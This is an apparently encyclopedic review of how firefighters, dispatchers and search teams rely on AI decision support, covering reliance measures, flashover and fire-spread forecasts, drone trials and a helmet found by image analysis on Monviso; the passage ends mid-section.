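# Reliance on AI decision support in emergency and rescue operations

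## Emergency decisions, AI advice and how reliance is measured

AI decision support is software that gives a person information, a prediction or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. In emergency and rescue work, its users are responders, the paid workers and trained volunteers who handle emergencies, such as firefighters, paramedics, dispatchers, and search and rescue workers. The software might transcribe a caller's words, forecast how a fire will grow, or mark the part of a map where a missing hiker probably is. Responders can act on that output or set it aside, and either choice can be a mistake because both software and people make errors. The harm often falls on someone other than the responder.

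Research on reliance on AI in emergencies combines two older lines of work. From the 1980s on, psychologists studied how fire officers decide at the scene. Others studied how people take advice, usually by asking volunteers for an opinion, showing them an adviser's opinion and asking again. Advice experiments now use AI as the adviser, and most take place at a computer, with members of the public and little at stake. Few researchers have watched responders use AI during a real rescue.

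### A building fire from call to rescue

When a fire starts at night on the second floor of a block of flats, a resident rings the emergency number (911 in the United States) and reaches a dispatcher. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, Ramos, a police chief, writes that the core of a dispatcher's work has remained largely unchanged since the 1980s: a person answers, enters the information into a computer system, sets a priority and sends a unit. Ramos has police calls in mind, but dispatchers handle fire calls in a similar way. They also have to work out the address, judge how many engines to send and tell the caller whether to leave or stay behind a closed door.

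AI can start helping before the dispatcher has finished the first question. Police1's *Smarter, faster, safer* reports that call takers in Delaware County, Pennsylvania, see an address on a map, a live transcript with translation and, within seconds, an automatic summary of the incident. The county's chief of emergency communications calls the address nearly 100% accurate, but this is a manager's impression, not a measurement. The police department in Sparks, Nevada, gives AI a larger role on its non-emergency line. An AI assistant answers every call and transfers possible emergencies to a dispatcher, according to Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*. Because the software makes the first sorting decision on those calls, this is a borderline case of decision support.

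At the scene, the incident commander, the officer in charge of all crews, takes over. The commander decides whether crews go inside or fight the fire from the street, which floors they search first, whether to call for more engines and when to pull everybody out. Commanders usually stand outside, see one or two sides of the building and hear about the rest by radio, so better information would help them a lot. *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground* (Krasuski, 2015) lists data that a research project called ICRA could collect: carbon monoxide, temperature and smoke density from sensors in the building, gas readings and infrared pictures from robots, residents' positions from their mobile phones, and firefighters' heart signals and breathing rates from wearable devices. Software would then turn the readings into terms a commander can grasp at once, for example by presenting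 the spread of temperatures in a room as a "respiratory risk".

Krasuski then asked whether software should only present such data well or also suggest decisions. He proposed a matrix that sets the possible states of the fire against the available decisions and gives the likely outcome of each pairing. He thought machines had the clearest advantage in calculating how much water and how many crews are needed and how long a deployment will take. The paper contains no experiment with commanders, but the distinction between presenting and suggesting has lasted. A commander who reads "620 °C behind the door" still has to draw a conclusion, whereas one who reads "withdraw" has to decide whether to accept the software's conclusion.

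The crew inside makes the decisions that nobody outside can make for them, such as whether the stairs feel sound, which door to open, whether to pass a hot corridor to reach a bedroom, and when their air is too low to go on. They may get advice from the commander by radio, or directly on a thermal camera or a display in the mask. When they bring someone out, paramedics decide whom to treat first and where to take each patient, and software can suggest answers to both questions.

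Each of these decisions affects the next. If an automatic summary of the call leaves out the words "third floor", the commander starts from a wrong picture of the fire without seeing a recommendation they could accept or refuse. Supervising managers oversee all of these decisions. The term here means anyone who directs or answers for responders' decisions, from a crew leader or the incident commander up to the head of the agency. The senior ones buy the software, write the rules for its use and review decisions afterwards.

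As of December 2026, emergency services mostly use AI to process speech, text and images, while AI that predicts danger at a scene is largely still being tested. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of US emergency call centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals who responded wanted it used first for call transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) reported the same three priorities, based on research by the professional association APCO International and the technology company RapidSOS. Both surveys' adoption figures combine centres that run AI on live calls with those still looking at products. Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical calls since 2023, and FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that experts want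 it to stop until the city completes a public evaluation. Milwaukee uses AI to train its operators and review their recorded calls but not during a call, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* (2026). In wildfire work, Inside Climate News found that drones were routinely used for infrared mapping, robotic supply vehicles were being trialled, and AI prediction of fire spread was still at the proof-of-concept stage. Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, counted 1,179 AI products on the market, 53% of them for disaster response, but judged from 2025 survey data that most state and local emergency management offices were at the earliest stages of adoption. Their catalogue lists products for sale, whether or not crews use them, and most need an internet connection, which a disaster can cut.

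### How experienced commanders decide

Fire commanders usually act on the first workable option they think of, rather than listing options and comparing them. Gary Klein and colleagues, who studied fireground commanders in the 1980s, called this faster process recognition-primed decision making. The commander takes in a few cues, such as the colour of the smoke, the age of the building and the state of the windows, and recognises a familiar kind of fire. From this, the commander knows what to expect next and which action normally works. The commander imagines carrying out that action and gives the order if no serious problem turns up. He or she considers a second option only if the first fails this check or the fire stops behaving as expected.

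By the time a forecast appears on a tablet, the commander may already have a diagnosis, and crews may be acting on it. Advice can then change the decision only if it contradicts the diagnosis, and a bare number is unlikely to make a commander revise a whole picture of the fire. Klein's account suggests that a warning would work better if it pointed to a cue the commander can check, such as a rising temperature in a room that everyone believes is clear. The experimental evidence for this is thin. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found that two common types of explanation, by example and by highlighting the features behind a prediction, had no clear effect on whether people relied on the right advice. However, almost all of those studies tested laypeople, who had no patterns learned from experience to check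 an explanation against.

AI advice can also arrive before the commander has made a first judgement. If the commander reads an AI summary on the drive to the fire, the summary helps to form that judgement, and nobody can then say what the commander would have thought without it.

How much commanders should defer to advice depends on how good their own intuition is. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, wrote a joint paper on this after years of disagreement. As Krasuski summarises it, they agreed that intuition can rest on real skill, but only where the environment offers reliable cues and the person has had long practice with good feedback. The same feeling of recognition can also come from a mental shortcut that does not fit the case. Krasuski doubts that fires give enough practice. He reads the two psychologists as requiring tens of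 thousands of hours, and reports that the most experienced commander in Warsaw had 1,256 hours in command, with feedback of middling quality.

That comparison is too harsh, because the figure counts only hours in command and leaves out what an officer learned at fires before promotion. Krasuski's other point, that expertise can be patchy, is harder to answer. An officer who has attended two hundred house fires may never have seen a fire in a chemical store, so their judgment may be a good reason to overrule the software at a house fire but not at a chemical store.

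### Trust and reliance

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is the attitude that a system will help in an uncertain situation where one could be harmed, a definition the paper takes from the researchers Lee and See. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice.

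Trust and reliance often go together. In the study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists more inclined to trust technology in general reported more trust in the AI and relied on it more. But a commander may have little trust in a program that predicts when a firefighter's air will run out and still order the crew out when it raises an alarm, because brigade rules require it. Another may praise the same program in a questionnaire and ignore it at the next fire. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI when they should.

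Overreliance means following wrong advice when one's own judgement would have been better. For example, an officer correctly thinks that a staircase is about to fail, but the software rates it as safe and the officer sends the crew up. Underreliance means rejecting right advice when one's own judgement is wrong, as when an officer believes a flat is empty, the software correctly locates a phone in the back bedroom, and nobody searches the room. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

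Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100 and a commander always obeys it. The results will be good, perhaps better than the commander could manage alone. Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, because the commander is merely complying and has no way of noticing the five errors. One can object that the person in the burning flat cares about the result, not how the commander reached it. This objection has force if the five errors are no worse than those commanders make unaided, but much less if they cluster in unusual buildings or if one of them kills a whole crew. An average over many cases doesn't show that difference, so researchers try to measure the two halves of appropriate reliance separately.

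### The measures, with numbers

Most of the measures of reliance come from a judge-advisor design, an experiment in which a person makes a first judgement, sees advice and then makes a final judgement. Haduong and Smith (2024) used this design in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, with 302 people recruited online. Each participant read 24 hotel reviews, decided whether each was genuine or fake and rated their own confidence. They then saw an AI verdict and could keep or change their answer. Because the experimenters know which reviews are fake and have both answers, they can tell whether a participant changed an answer after seeing the advice and whether the change was correct.

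For judgements in the form of a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a commander expects flashover, the moment when nearly everything in a room that can burn ignites at once, in 10 minutes. The AI forecasts 4 minutes, and the commander settles on 7. The weight is (7 − 10) / (4 − 10) = 0.5, meaning the commander moved halfway to the forecast. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first judgement, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, a small change in judgement can produce a large weight. For example, a commander who starts at 10 minutes, sees a forecast of 9 and settles on 8 has a weight of 2.

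A weight of 0.5 also does not show whether the commander was right to revise the estimate. The revision was too small if flashover comes after 4 minutes, and a mistake if it comes after 10. The commander must also still decide when to order the crew out. If the crew needs 3 minutes to leave, a commander who expects flashover in 7 can leave them inside for another 4, which is exactly when the AI forecasts flashover.

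When the answer is yes or no, researchers can count right and wrong decisions. *Relative AI reliance* measures how often people switch to the AI's advice when their first judgement was wrong and the advice was right. A low score indicates underreliance. If commanders switch in 45 of 60 such cases, the score is 75%. *Relative self-reliance* measures how often people keep their first judgement when it was right and the advice was wrong. A low score here indicates overreliance. If commanders keep their judgement in 30 of 40 such cases, the score is also 75%.

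Küper and colleagues applied both measures to 223 dermatologists, who each judged 24 cases online from photographs of skin lesions. The doctors changed a wrong answer after right advice in 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance of 10%. They kept a right answer against wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases, or 86%. The advice therefore corrected 139 errors and caused 82, a net gain of 57 in roughly 5,350 judgements, so accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. The dermatologists had an average of 15 years' experience, and their main failing was to ignore good advice. However, no patient depended on their answers, and they worked without the smoke and noise of a fireground, so the results are only weak evidence that experts there may be hard to persuade.

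### Why agreement does not prove reliance

Software logs make it easy to count how often a user's final answer matches the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this the agreement fraction and pairs it with the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Each appears in eight of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The following invented figures show how little these two measures reveal. Two fire brigades each make 300 yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a roof will hold for ten more minutes, and receive the same advice.

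| First judgement | AI advice | Cases | Brigade A | Brigade B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 160 | All stay right | All stay right |
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 45 switch | 15 switch |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 10 switch | 40 switch |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | All stay wrong | All stay wrong |
| **Agreement fraction** | | 300 | 85% | 85% |
| **Switch fraction** | | 100 | 55% | 55% |
| **Correct final judgements** | | 300 | 78% | 58% |

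Both brigades were right in 67% of cases before they saw any advice. The advice raised brigade A's accuracy to 78% and lowered brigade B's to 58%, but the agreement and switch fractions were the same in both. In each brigade, officers already held the AI's opinion in 200 of the 255 cases where they ended up agreeing with it. A dispatch manager's report that staff accept 85% of the software's suggestions could therefore describe either brigade, or staff who reach the same answers without looking at the suggestions.

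The same data can give two different counts of overreliance, depending on the definition. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice counts as overreliance. Ten of their 22 studies use this definition, and by it Brigade A has 50 cases. By the narrower definition given above it has 10, because in the other 40 the officer was wrong from the start and the AI changed nothing. Readers who compare overreliance rates across studies therefore need to check which cases each study counted.

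### What each kind of study can show

Surveys are cheap and can reach people who could not be brought together in a laboratory. They can show what responders have heard of, what their agency has bought and what they fear, but they are poor evidence of what people do. Haduong and Smith make this point about an earlier study of business managers, which had the advantage of surveying people with real responsibilities but relied on their accounts of their behaviour instead of observing it.

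Satisfaction scores should be read with the same caution. In *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026), Google describes a tool that transcribes fire-service radio for Watch Duty, a nonprofit alert app whose volunteers check each incident before they warn the public. The volunteers' satisfaction with their transcription tools rose from 35% to 92%, but on poor audio 22% of words were still wrong, down from 38%. The satisfaction score doesn't measure how often volunteers catch these errors, such as a misheard street name.

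Researchers record behaviour in simulations that range from a web page of photographs to a virtual fire. They can plant wrong advice without hurting anyone, repeat the same case with many people and collect a first judgement each time. Some run a Wizard-of-Oz study, secretly producing the output that participants believe comes from an AI. They then have full control over the errors, but the study lacks the odd and irregular mistakes of a real system. Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI in some way, and 20 used laypeople or online workers.

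The error rate is often artificial too. Haduong and Smith's classifier was right 86% of the time on its test data, but they chose reviews for the experiment so that half of the advice was wrong. Participants who see that many errors may grow warier than a dispatcher whose software fails once a week. Asking participants for a judgement before they see the advice could also change the result, because people may defend an answer they have just given.

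Field exercises send real crews in real gear into a training building with smoke and bad radio reception to search for a dummy. The instructors placed the dummy, so they can tell whether advice about its position was right. The exercises reproduce the noise, the effort and the way a crew talks over a decision. But each run takes hours to set up, which keeps samples small, and everyone knows that no real victim is in danger. Safety officers will also refuse to allow some of the wrong advice that researchers would most like to test, such as telling a crew that a failing floor is sound.

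Live trials are the only studies with real consequences. When researchers randomly assign the AI to some shifts or calls, the difference in outcomes between the two groups shows what the software changed, and nobody has to record a judgement before seeing its advice. These trials are better at showing whether a tool helps than how people used it, because an unchanged outcome could mean that the advice was poor or that staff ignored good advice. It can also be hard to establish whether the advice was right. If a commander withdraws a crew after a warning of a 30% chance of collapse and the roof holds, the warning may still have been correct, because most roofs with that risk hold. Whether a 30% risk justifies withdrawing depends on the potential harm from staying and from leaving. Researchers have run randomised trials in emergency dispatch, where call recordings and hospital records can establish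 what was wrong with the patient, whereas a burnt-out building seldom provides such clear evidence.

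## AI advice about fire, smoke, structures and other hazards

Sensors, drones or robots take readings, and a model turns them into a description or forecast of the hazard. A screen or voice presents the result, usually to the incident commander, who decides whether to give the crew an order. Engineers have tested the technical steps far more thoroughly than the human ones, so they often know how close a forecast came to the real temperature but seldom know whether anyone left a room because of it.

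### From the sensor to the order

Xie, Zeng and colleagues tested one such system in a three-storey training building at Hong Kong's fire academy (*AIoT-powered building digital twin for smart firefighting and super real-time fire forecast*). Wireless sensors on the ceiling of one floor measured the temperature every six seconds and sent it by radio to a logger about 50 metres away, which passed it to a server. A neural network uses the last minute of readings to estimate the temperature across the whole floor 60 seconds later. The system maps these temperatures at the height of the sensors, 2.7 metres above the ground. The commander can set the temperature above which the map marks an area as dangerous, and then direct crews around those areas.

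The commander still has to interpret the map. Firefighters often crawl because the air near the floor is cooler, so the commander has to judge what a ceiling temperature means for a crawling crew. The crew also gets less warning than the commander does. If the commander needs 20 seconds to notice and understand a forecast made 60 seconds ahead, and another 10 to reach the crew by radio, the crew has 30 seconds to get out.

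Researchers at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) trained their network on 75 simulated fires, because repeating real building fires that many times is impractical, and then checked it against full-scale burns. PolyU's *Super Real-Time Fire Forecasting Sets a New Benchmark for Urban Resilience* gives typical errors of less than 5 °C at most sensor locations, with forecasts slightly less precise than the live map. These figures cover only temperature, and a commander could still misread an accurate map.

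A newer version also recommends actions. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Smart Fire Forecast with LLM-Powered Emergency Response*, connected a temperature model to a large language model so that a commander can ask questions in ordinary words and get advice for each room, such as limited entry with cooling. They compared GPT-4o's answers when it had no data from the fire, six sensor readings or the full temperature map. Answers based on the map came closest to a reference plan. But the researchers had written that plan themselves from the temperature distribution, using 60 °C as the limit for judging risk and entry. Most of the scores measured shared words or similar meaning, so a high score means that the advice resembled the developers' own plan. Crews in protective clothing can work in rooms hotter than 60 °C, so following the plan might keep them from people they could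 have reached.

Fire can also destroy the sensors that measure it. When a sensor fails, the 2026 system estimates its reading from the others. In a test burn, these estimates followed the real trend, but the fire peaked at about 62 °C and the researchers simulated the sensor failure. In a hotter fire, several sensors might fail within seconds of each other.

The links between the machines can also fail. Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 responders in eight countries for *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*. The responders listed slow and unstable connections to sensors among their difficulties at a scene, along with delayed messages between team members, darkness, debris, false information and safe-seeming areas that suddenly became dangerous. When an area becomes dangerous, a late message can do more harm than a missing one, because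 a crew may enter a room relying on a map that was right two minutes earlier.

### Flashover and collapse forecasts

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a program called P-Flash to predict flashover from the heat detectors in a house. Most of these detectors stop working at about 150 °C, while flashover typically begins near 600 °C. P-Flash therefore extrapolates from the readings a detector sent before it failed and from detectors in other rooms.

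NIST's *How AI Could Alert Firefighters of Imminent Danger* describes how the team simulated 5,041 fires in a three-bedroom house, varying which furniture caught fire and which doors and windows were open. They trained the program, P-Flash, on 4,033 of these fires, adjusted it on 504 and used the remaining 504 for a final test. P-Flash made correct predictions one minute ahead in about 86% of the simulated fires, and most of its errors were warnings that came too early.

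The team then tested P-Flash on temperatures from 13 real fires that the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories had lit in a house with the same layout. This time they asked for a warning only up to 30 seconds ahead, which should have been easier. P-Flash did well when the fire started in an open area such as the kitchen or living room, but when it started in a closed bedroom, the program almost never predicted an imminent flashover. Temperatures in the real burns had risen nearly twice as fast as in the simulations, probably because a small closed room traps heat, whereas many of the experiments behind the simulations took place in open laboratories. A crew searching bedrooms for sleeping residents would have had little chance of a warning, and might have taken the lack of one as a sign of safety.

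NIST's next program, FlashNet, was trained on a much wider range of buildings. *AI May Come to the Rescue of Future Firefighters* reports that it predicted flashover 30 seconds ahead with up to 92.1% accuracy, across more than 41,000 simulated fires in 17 kinds of home. It also missed fewer flashovers than five other programs. FlashNet had not been tested in a real fire when NIST published these figures in 2022, and P-Flash's failure in closed bedrooms is a good reason not to expect 92.1% accuracy in a burning house.

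Systems that use cameras don't need detectors in the building. *Predicting Rapid Fire Growth (Flashover) Using Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Yun, Bustos and Lu, 2018) reports using video from a firefighter's body camera to predict a flashover up to 55 seconds before it happened. The researchers called the tests preliminary and had few videos of flashovers to train on.

To forecast a collapse, software needs to know how heat weakens the particular structure. A detailed simulation can take hundreds or thousands of hours, which is too long during a fire. *Rapid forecasting of the structural failure* describes a way to avoid this delay by training a network in advance on simulations of a full-scale aluminium roof structure. This method is better suited to a stadium or an airport hall that engineers have already modelled than to an ordinary house that no one has modelled.

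There appear to be no published trials in which working crews receive flashover or collapse warnings and then decide whether to leave. NIST tested its flashover programs on simulations and on recorded temperatures, and in April 2025 its *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Smart Firefighting* still described flashover prediction and a heart monitor for firefighters as tools in development. It is therefore unknown how often a crew would obey a warning, or ignore one after several false alarms.

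### The accuracy that responders ask for

Ruan and colleagues asked their 22 responders how accurate AI-generated "semantic information" would have to be. The term means labels and relations that software adds to raw sensor data, such as an object's identity, its distance and the risk it poses. The 20 who gave a figure wanted, on average, 74.6% accuracy before they would trust the information and 67.8% before they would find it useful. Ruan and colleagues take the gap to mean that responders are willing to use information they do not fully trust, which fits the distinction between trust and reliance.

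The survey measured only stated willingness. No respondent had to work with a system that was wrong in a third of cases, and people might answer differently after following bad advice into the wrong room. The researchers recruited respondents through their own professional contacts, and most already had a favourable view of robots. The most useful answers came from the two people who declined to name a figure. One would accept any accuracy as long as responders knew how reliable the output was. The other said that the required accuracy depended on the situation, and that a sensor ought to do better than human perception.

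Accuracy is hard to interpret because it counts a missed hazard and a false alarm as equal errors. In a hypothetical set of 200 rooms, 20 of which will flash over within a minute, a system that misses all 20 flashovers is 90% accurate, and so is one that predicts all 20 but raises 20 false alarms.

| Program | Flashovers it warns of | Flashovers it misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
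| A | 18 | 2 | 48 | 75% |
| B | 5 | 15 | 35 | 75% |
| C, which never warns | 0 | 20 | 0 | 90% |

Programs A and B both reach the accuracy that the average respondent wanted before trusting a program, but a crew relying on B would face 15 flashovers without warning, compared with 2 for a crew relying on A. Program C has the highest accuracy but is useless because it never warns of a flashover. It scores well only because most rooms are safe at any given moment.

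Two other measures separate the errors. *Recall* is the share of real hazards that the program warns of, and *precision* is the share of its warnings that are right. Program A has a recall of 18 out of 20, or 90%, but a precision of 18 out of 66, or 27%. Nearly three in four of its alarms are false, and each may pull a crew away from someone who needs help. Whether that is acceptable depends on how one weighs the crew's safety against the victim's, and on whether crews would still react to the alarm after so many false ones.

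Some false alarms or misses can be worse than others, and an accuracy figure alone doesn't show how bad the errors are. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) used a simulated AI with an average accuracy of 75%. In eight trials it suggested the best target five times, a middling one twice and the worst one once. Counting a middling suggestion as half right gives (5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 8 = 0.75. A person who knew only the 75% could not tell that one suggestion in eight was the worst available. Similarly, PolyU (2024) claims that its SureFire system forecasts fires one to three minutes ahead with more than 90% accuracy, but a commander would want to know what happened in the remaining cases before relying on it.

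*Assessment of deep learning models integrated with weather and environmental variables* (2025) compared the best AI models with FARSITE, a widely used fire spread model that does not use AI, on the 2023 Maui fires. FARSITE had higher precision but lower recall, meaning that a larger share of the area it predicted would burn did burn, but it missed more of the area that burned. A team deciding which streets to evacuate might therefore prefer the AI models, while a team with few fire engines to place might prefer FARSITE.

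Most spread models give each square of a map a probability of burning, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which a square goes inside the danger line. A lower cutoff produces fewer misses and more false alarms. *WildfireSpreadBench* (2026) tested six models and found that the best one under a common research score, which needs no cutoff, was not the best at a cutoff of 0.5. Fire teams need a cutoff to draw lines on maps, so they could choose the wrong model if they relied on that score. *Modular Deep Learning Mechanisms for Auditable Next-Day Wildfire Spread Prediction* (2026) recommends that its model remain an aid under an analyst's supervision and that developers first try it on past fires with fire behaviour analysts. The model uses daily observations in squares about a kilometre wide, which are too coarse for a crew to judge whether a particular road will stay open.

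### Judging distances through smoke

*Ground-Truth Depth in Vision Language Models* (Gutierrez Maquilon, Hueber and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that recorded people's judgements rather than their opinions. A robot filmed an office in which a manikin played an unconscious victim. Sixteen participants, with an average age of 48, stood outside and watched the video in a headset, which added virtual toxic smoke. They estimated the robot's distance from the manikin and from a window that could serve as an exit. Six of them had some familiarity with emergency work, ranging from being a firefighter to having attended a first-aid course.

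Everyone first made both estimates from the video alone. Nine people then repeated the task with a vision-language model, software that answers questions about pictures. It described the scene aloud and in writing but could only estimate distances from an ordinary image. The other seven used the same model with distances measured by a depth camera on the robot. The table gives average estimates before and after people used the AI, and workload on a seven-point scale.

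| | AI with pictures only (9 people) | AI with measured distances (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Manikin, really 3.22 m away | 2.81 m, then 2.56 m | 2.64 m, then 2.97 m |
| Window, really 4.45 m away | 3.88 m, then 3.75 m | 4.56 m, then 4.37 m |
| Workload with AI (2.56 with video alone) | 3.30 | 3.29 |

With measured distances, the error in the average estimate for the manikin fell from 58 to 25 centimetres. For the window it fell only from 11 to 8 centimetres, but some very poor guesses had cancelled each other out in the first average. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, dropped from 2.29 metres to 0.24. Without measured distances, the AI made the average estimates slightly worse. Participants were still slightly more confident in their answers with it than with video alone, though chance could explain the difference.

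People in the measured-distance group probably repeated the system's estimate. A sample message in the paper gives the manikin's distance as about 2.93 metres, very close to the group's average answer of 2.97. If the messages during the test were similar, participants followed the advice almost exactly, and most of the remaining error came from the system. Following the advice was sensible here because it was better than their own guesses. The experiment did not test whether they would notice if the depth camera was badly wrong.

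Gutierrez Maquilon and colleagues conclude that measured distances improved awareness of the scene without increasing workload, but the claim about workload is doubtful. Average workload was almost identical with the two kinds of AI, and higher than with video alone. The increase was statistically significant among the nine people and not among the seven, but seven people are too few to rule out an increase. Everyone also estimated the same two distances twice, and no group repeated the task on video alone, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The smoke appeared only in the headset, so the depth camera was operating in clear air. Real smoke can interfere with such cameras and might prevent the measurements that made the AI useful.

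### Commanders with too much to watch

A correct warning doesn't help a commander who has no time to read it. Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* that decision support is still little used at the scene, partly because many systems are built on a wrong idea of how commanders decide. They work on EMERDEC, an Austrian project whose partners include the Vienna Fire Department. Command manuals describe a cycle of gathering information, listing options, comparing them and choosing one, and many systems supply data for that cycle. Commanders who act on the first workable option skip this cycle, so extra data gives them more to read but little help. The paper bases this argument on earlier research and past accidents and does not measure reliance itself.

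One of those accidents is the 2013 explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas. Crews treated the fire as an ordinary building fire, the ammonium nitrate stored there detonated, and several firefighters died. Kern and colleagues are inconsistent about what the crews knew. They write in one place that the crews had heard about the large quantities of ammonium nitrate but did not realise how quickly it could explode, and in another that this information was not readily available. This matters for tool design because a list of stored chemicals would have helped crews who did not know about the ammonium nitrate, while crews who did know needed a warning to stay away.

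The same project tested a tool with real incident commanders. When firefighters enter smoke with breathing apparatus, someone outside records their entry times and cylinder pressures on a board. If a cylinder drops from 300 to 240 bar in eight minutes, the wearer is using 7.5 bar a minute and will reach a reserve of 60 bar in another 24 minutes. If hard work doubles the rate, only 12 minutes remain. In *Integrating Firefighters' Individual Physical State in Enhanced Automated Respiratory Protection Monitoring*, Koenczoel, Huber and colleagues (2026) added each wearer's physical strain to an automated board, using a display bar that fills up and turns from green to red. A red display bar gives the commander a reason to check again when a firefighter reports "all fine" over the radio.

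The study put 63 active commanders from professional and volunteer brigades into a virtual basement fire with a person missing, and analysed data from 60. Each commander was randomly assigned either the ordinary board or the extended one. The crew rescued the missing person in the simpler version of the incident, but sent a mayday call and then lost contact in the harder one. Afterwards, the commanders rated how demanding the task had been.

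The extended board lowered mental load in the simpler incident and raised it in the mayday, so it made no difference on average. With the ordinary board, load was about the same in both incidents. The increase is a problem for the tool because a mayday is when a commander most needs to know how the crew is doing. However, the commanders were using the new display for the first time, and practice might reduce the added load. The strain values were also simulated, whereas a real system would take them from heart signals. A higher load does not prove that the display did harm, because a commander may work harder and decide better. Koenczoel and colleagues report no decisions or reaction times in this paper, so it is unknown whether anyone called a crew out sooner because of a red bar.

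*Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (Li, Katsiuba and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier field trial with two Swiss volunteer brigades in autumn 2022. The brigades responded to a staged building fire with a smoke machine and a staged forest fire with real flames. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, 67 firefighters worked with drones that seemed to fly themselves but were steered by hidden operators. The drones took off about a minute after the alarm and could reach the scene five to ten minutes before the crews, so a commander could start assigning tasks on the way to the fire.

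The published findings come mainly from 50 interviews, half with brigade members and the rest with bystanders and people who played victims. Only two firefighters, one in each exercise, used the screen showing the drones' messages and video. The officer in the first exercise struggled to pick out the important messages, and the researchers added a priority list before the second. Firefighters preferred the drones' lights to spoken instructions. They had to attend to spoken instructions at once, but the lights stayed visible until they had time to act on them.

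One firefighter expected crews to rely on the drones too much and stop checking an area after "the drone went looking and it didn't find anything". This is plausible, but it was a prediction made in an interview, and the trial did not measure how often crews skipped a check. The commander of the first exercise was wary of relying on the drones and would not take one on a mission before practising with it ten times.

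Commanders in the Swiss trial wanted an extra officer to filter the drones' information. The fire service in Rotterdam plans to create such a post for AIDA, a system that will find people in drone video and predict which vehicles an incident needs. For *Human Values for Responsible Decision-Support for Fire Services*, Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx discussed the plan in ten focus groups with 40 staff, mostly dispatchers and incident commanders. None had used AIDA in an incident, so their answers are expectations. In one scenario, the rules require two fire engines, AIDA predicts that one is enough, and the new officer agrees and passes the advice to the dispatcher. Participants wanted this officer to reduce the dispatcher's workload without making decisions, and to know the dispatcher's and incident commander's jobs well enough to judge what each needed at any moment.

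The two wishes are hard to reconcile. An officer who withholds a warning to spare a busy commander has already decided that the warning does not matter. A study that recorded only the commander's choices would miss that decision.

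## AI advice on where missing or trapped people are

When AI helps search for a person, much of the work is filtering its output. A drone or camera takes pictures, and a detector, a program trained to recognise people or their belongings, marks each place where someone might be. A reviewer accepts or dismisses each mark. The team then decides which accepted marks to visit, in what order and by which route, perhaps using a hazard map. Nobody visits a dismissed mark, so if the reviewer wrongly dismisses one, a person may die without anyone noticing the mistake.

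### Choosing where to look

A search team has to choose an area before it launches a drone. The University of Glasgow's *Computer model that 'thinks' like a missing person* (2025) describes software that simulates people lost outdoors, based on accounts of what real lost people did. The software turns the simulations into a heat map of where a missing person might be.

More detail on a map of where a lost person might be does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Wang and Lau, in *Level of detail in visualization for human autonomy teaming*, compared four versions of a lost-person model that helped people direct searchers and drones. People made more accurate decisions with the least detailed version, but they took longer. They may have done more of the thinking themselves, which would explain both results.

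Language models can also suggest where to search, but they sometimes invent facts. *Post-Hoc Knowledge Grounding for Verifiable Multi-Agent Search and Rescue Decision Support* describes a check on a system of seven AI agents that predicts a missing person's condition and the terrain where they probably are. The check compares each prediction with about 12,000 past cases from an international database of search incidents, then accepts, flags or rejects it and shows the evidence. An accepted prediction fits past cases but may still be wrong about the current one. The check is also less likely to accept an unusual prediction, even if it is correct, and people who are still missing after an ordinary search may well have done something unusual.

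### A find on Monviso

In July 2025 Italy's mountain and cave rescue corps, CNSAS, used image-analysis software to find the body of Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old doctor who had disappeared the previous September. According to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*, clues from Ivaldo's phone led rescuers to the north face of Monviso, a 3,841-metre mountain near the French border. The search area covered 183 hectares of steep ground and hanging glaciers, much of it too dangerous to search on foot. Drones took 2,600 pictures in five hours. The software analysed them the same afternoon and picked out a cluster of red pixels, which turned out to be Ivaldo's helmet.

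Newser's *AI Helps Rapidly Crack Yearlong Mystery in Alps* estimates that people might have needed weeks or months to examine every picture. One reviewer spending a minute on each picture would need about 43 hours, so the article's estimate assumes much slower inspection. That may be realistic when a helmet fills only a few pixels of a large picture.

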